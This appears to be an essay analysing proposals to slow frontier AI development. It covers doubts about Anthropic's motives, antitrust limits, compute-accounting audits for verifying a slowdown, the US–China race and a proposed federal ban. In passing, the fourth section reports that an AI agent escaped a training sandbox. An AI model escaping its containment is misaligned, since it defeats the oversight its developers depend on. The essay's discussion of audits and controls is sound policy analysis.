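Critics pointed out that the people asking for a slowdown were ahead in the race. Karpf's first objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just reported two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and is willing to assume the concern is sincere, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

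Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a test of sincerity. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research but would let everyone else have access to it. Nobody could then use the best model to push the frontier forward, and the leader would not gain more power over the rest. Anthropic does nearly the reverse, since it uses its best models for research and has held back general release of new ones. Its 14-day wait is a very small move in Howard's direction. Howard's scheme is seriously flawed as a safety measure because giving everyone the most dangerous model would make misuse much easier. Howard doesn't want self-improvement slowed anyway.

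Other sceptics doubt the danger itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train", and another critic thought the increase in AI-written code showed only that the technology was useful. METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic has considerably weakened the second criticism.

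The proposals give some evidence about motive. A waiting period suits the leader, because every company waits and the order stays the same. Amodei likewise writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Followers benefit more from a cap on ability, because they can catch up once the leader reaches it. Amodei has asked for thresholds as well as waiting periods, and wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so he isn't simply asking for rules that protect Anthropic from smaller rivals.

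Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow, and delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, it paused training and testing of its most capable models at "a real competitive cost". These measures cost the companies little compared with what they earn, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the delay. None of this answers Karpf's complaint, which would stand even if every executive were sincere. The part of Amodei's plan that takes the decision away from Amodei himself would remedy it.

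### Antitrust law

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to stop. Under American law, agreements between competitors to limit output are highly suspect, and an agreement not to train bigger models this year could look like one. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. The possibility of prosecution is enough to make company lawyers cautious, even if prosecutors would never bring a case.

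Developers could avoid the antitrust problem in two ways. If a statute sets the limit, they don't need to agree among themselves. Otherwise each company could decide on its own to adopt the same public limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal this way, with labs using the measure "individually". Separate decisions are legally safer but weaker, because a lab can drop its limit without breaking an agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to ask Congress to act, but it hardly justifies a company's refusal to take steps it could take alone, such as extending a waiting period.

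### Checking a slowdown

A company could claim to have slowed down while using the same chips on the same research under another name. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose checking this through computing power. Each developer would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, who ran it, and the model and data involved. The log would use a common unit for different chips and separate jobs that advance capabilities from those that don't, and the company would publish the totals. In their illustration, a developer that hasn't slowed down uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research, while one that has uses 20% for that research and 51% for customers.

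The two researchers acknowledge that their basic method wouldn't work against a company determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a developer that reported using 20% might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. An auditor could therefore miss some cheating and still be confident that a large slowdown had happened. The auditor couldn't confirm a small slowdown, such as from 66% to 60%, because the change would be no larger than the error.

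The harder problem is deciding which jobs advance capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that one could count everything an AI company does as capabilities research. That would be easy to enforce, but the company would have no reason to use its remaining chips for safety, and outsiders would lose access to its models. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety and product work and to count doubtful jobs as capabilities research, because a loophole does more damage than mislabeling a harmless job. They also ignore jobs that use little computing power, which is reasonable while progress depends on large experiments but would become dangerous if researchers found ways to make big advances with small ones.

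OpenAI's first framework exempted "safety-enhancing development" from its halt without defining the term, so drawing the line in advance is an improvement. It would also help with the speed limit, which requires a company to show that it kept its newest model out of capabilities research for 60 days.

### China

Amodei opposes a pause mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Anthropic argues that America's advantage in computing power is the main thing holding China back. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, published to argue for keeping that lead, it describes the present task as largely to "avoid squandering our advantage".

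The American lead over China limits how far the United States could slow down alone. If the proposed speed limit delayed each new generation of American models by 30 to 45 days, and Chinese labs kept their previous pace, a lead of six to 12 months would last four to 12 generations. That is enough for the speed limit but leaves little room for a stop of several years. This calculation is pessimistic, because followers who learn from the leader slow down when the leader does.

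Amodei would protect the lead by tightening controls on chip exports while seeking agreements with China on safety. These aims conflict, because a Chinese official could easily read the plan as an offer to freeze the race while America is ahead, and would then have little reason to accept inspections. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a related objection, that Amodei fears drone swarms, mass propaganda and AI-run dictatorship, yet uses the fear of China's government to justify building the technology that would make them possible.

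Agreement on narrower matters looks more feasible. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move. Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on red lines for AI in Beijing in 2024. Through a hotline, each government would learn about the other's accidents. That wouldn't stop AI development, but evidence of shared danger is probably the best argument for a joint halt.

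### Senator Sanders's proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban, the nearest counterpart in American politics to the scientists' calls. The executives offer to slow down and to let officials block particular models, while a ban would begin by prohibiting the work, as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposed.

A federal ban would bind every developer in the United States, but not those in China. No American company could point to another's recklessness as a reason to continue, and antitrust law would not be an obstacle. The ban would need a definition that inspectors can apply, which the scientists' statement lacked, and the dispute over perplexity suggests that one would be hard to write.

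Amodei's view that a stop is infeasible is a weaker argument against a ban than against a voluntary pause, because whether Congress can pass a ban depends partly on how hard the companies lobby against it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump would have to sign a ban, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.
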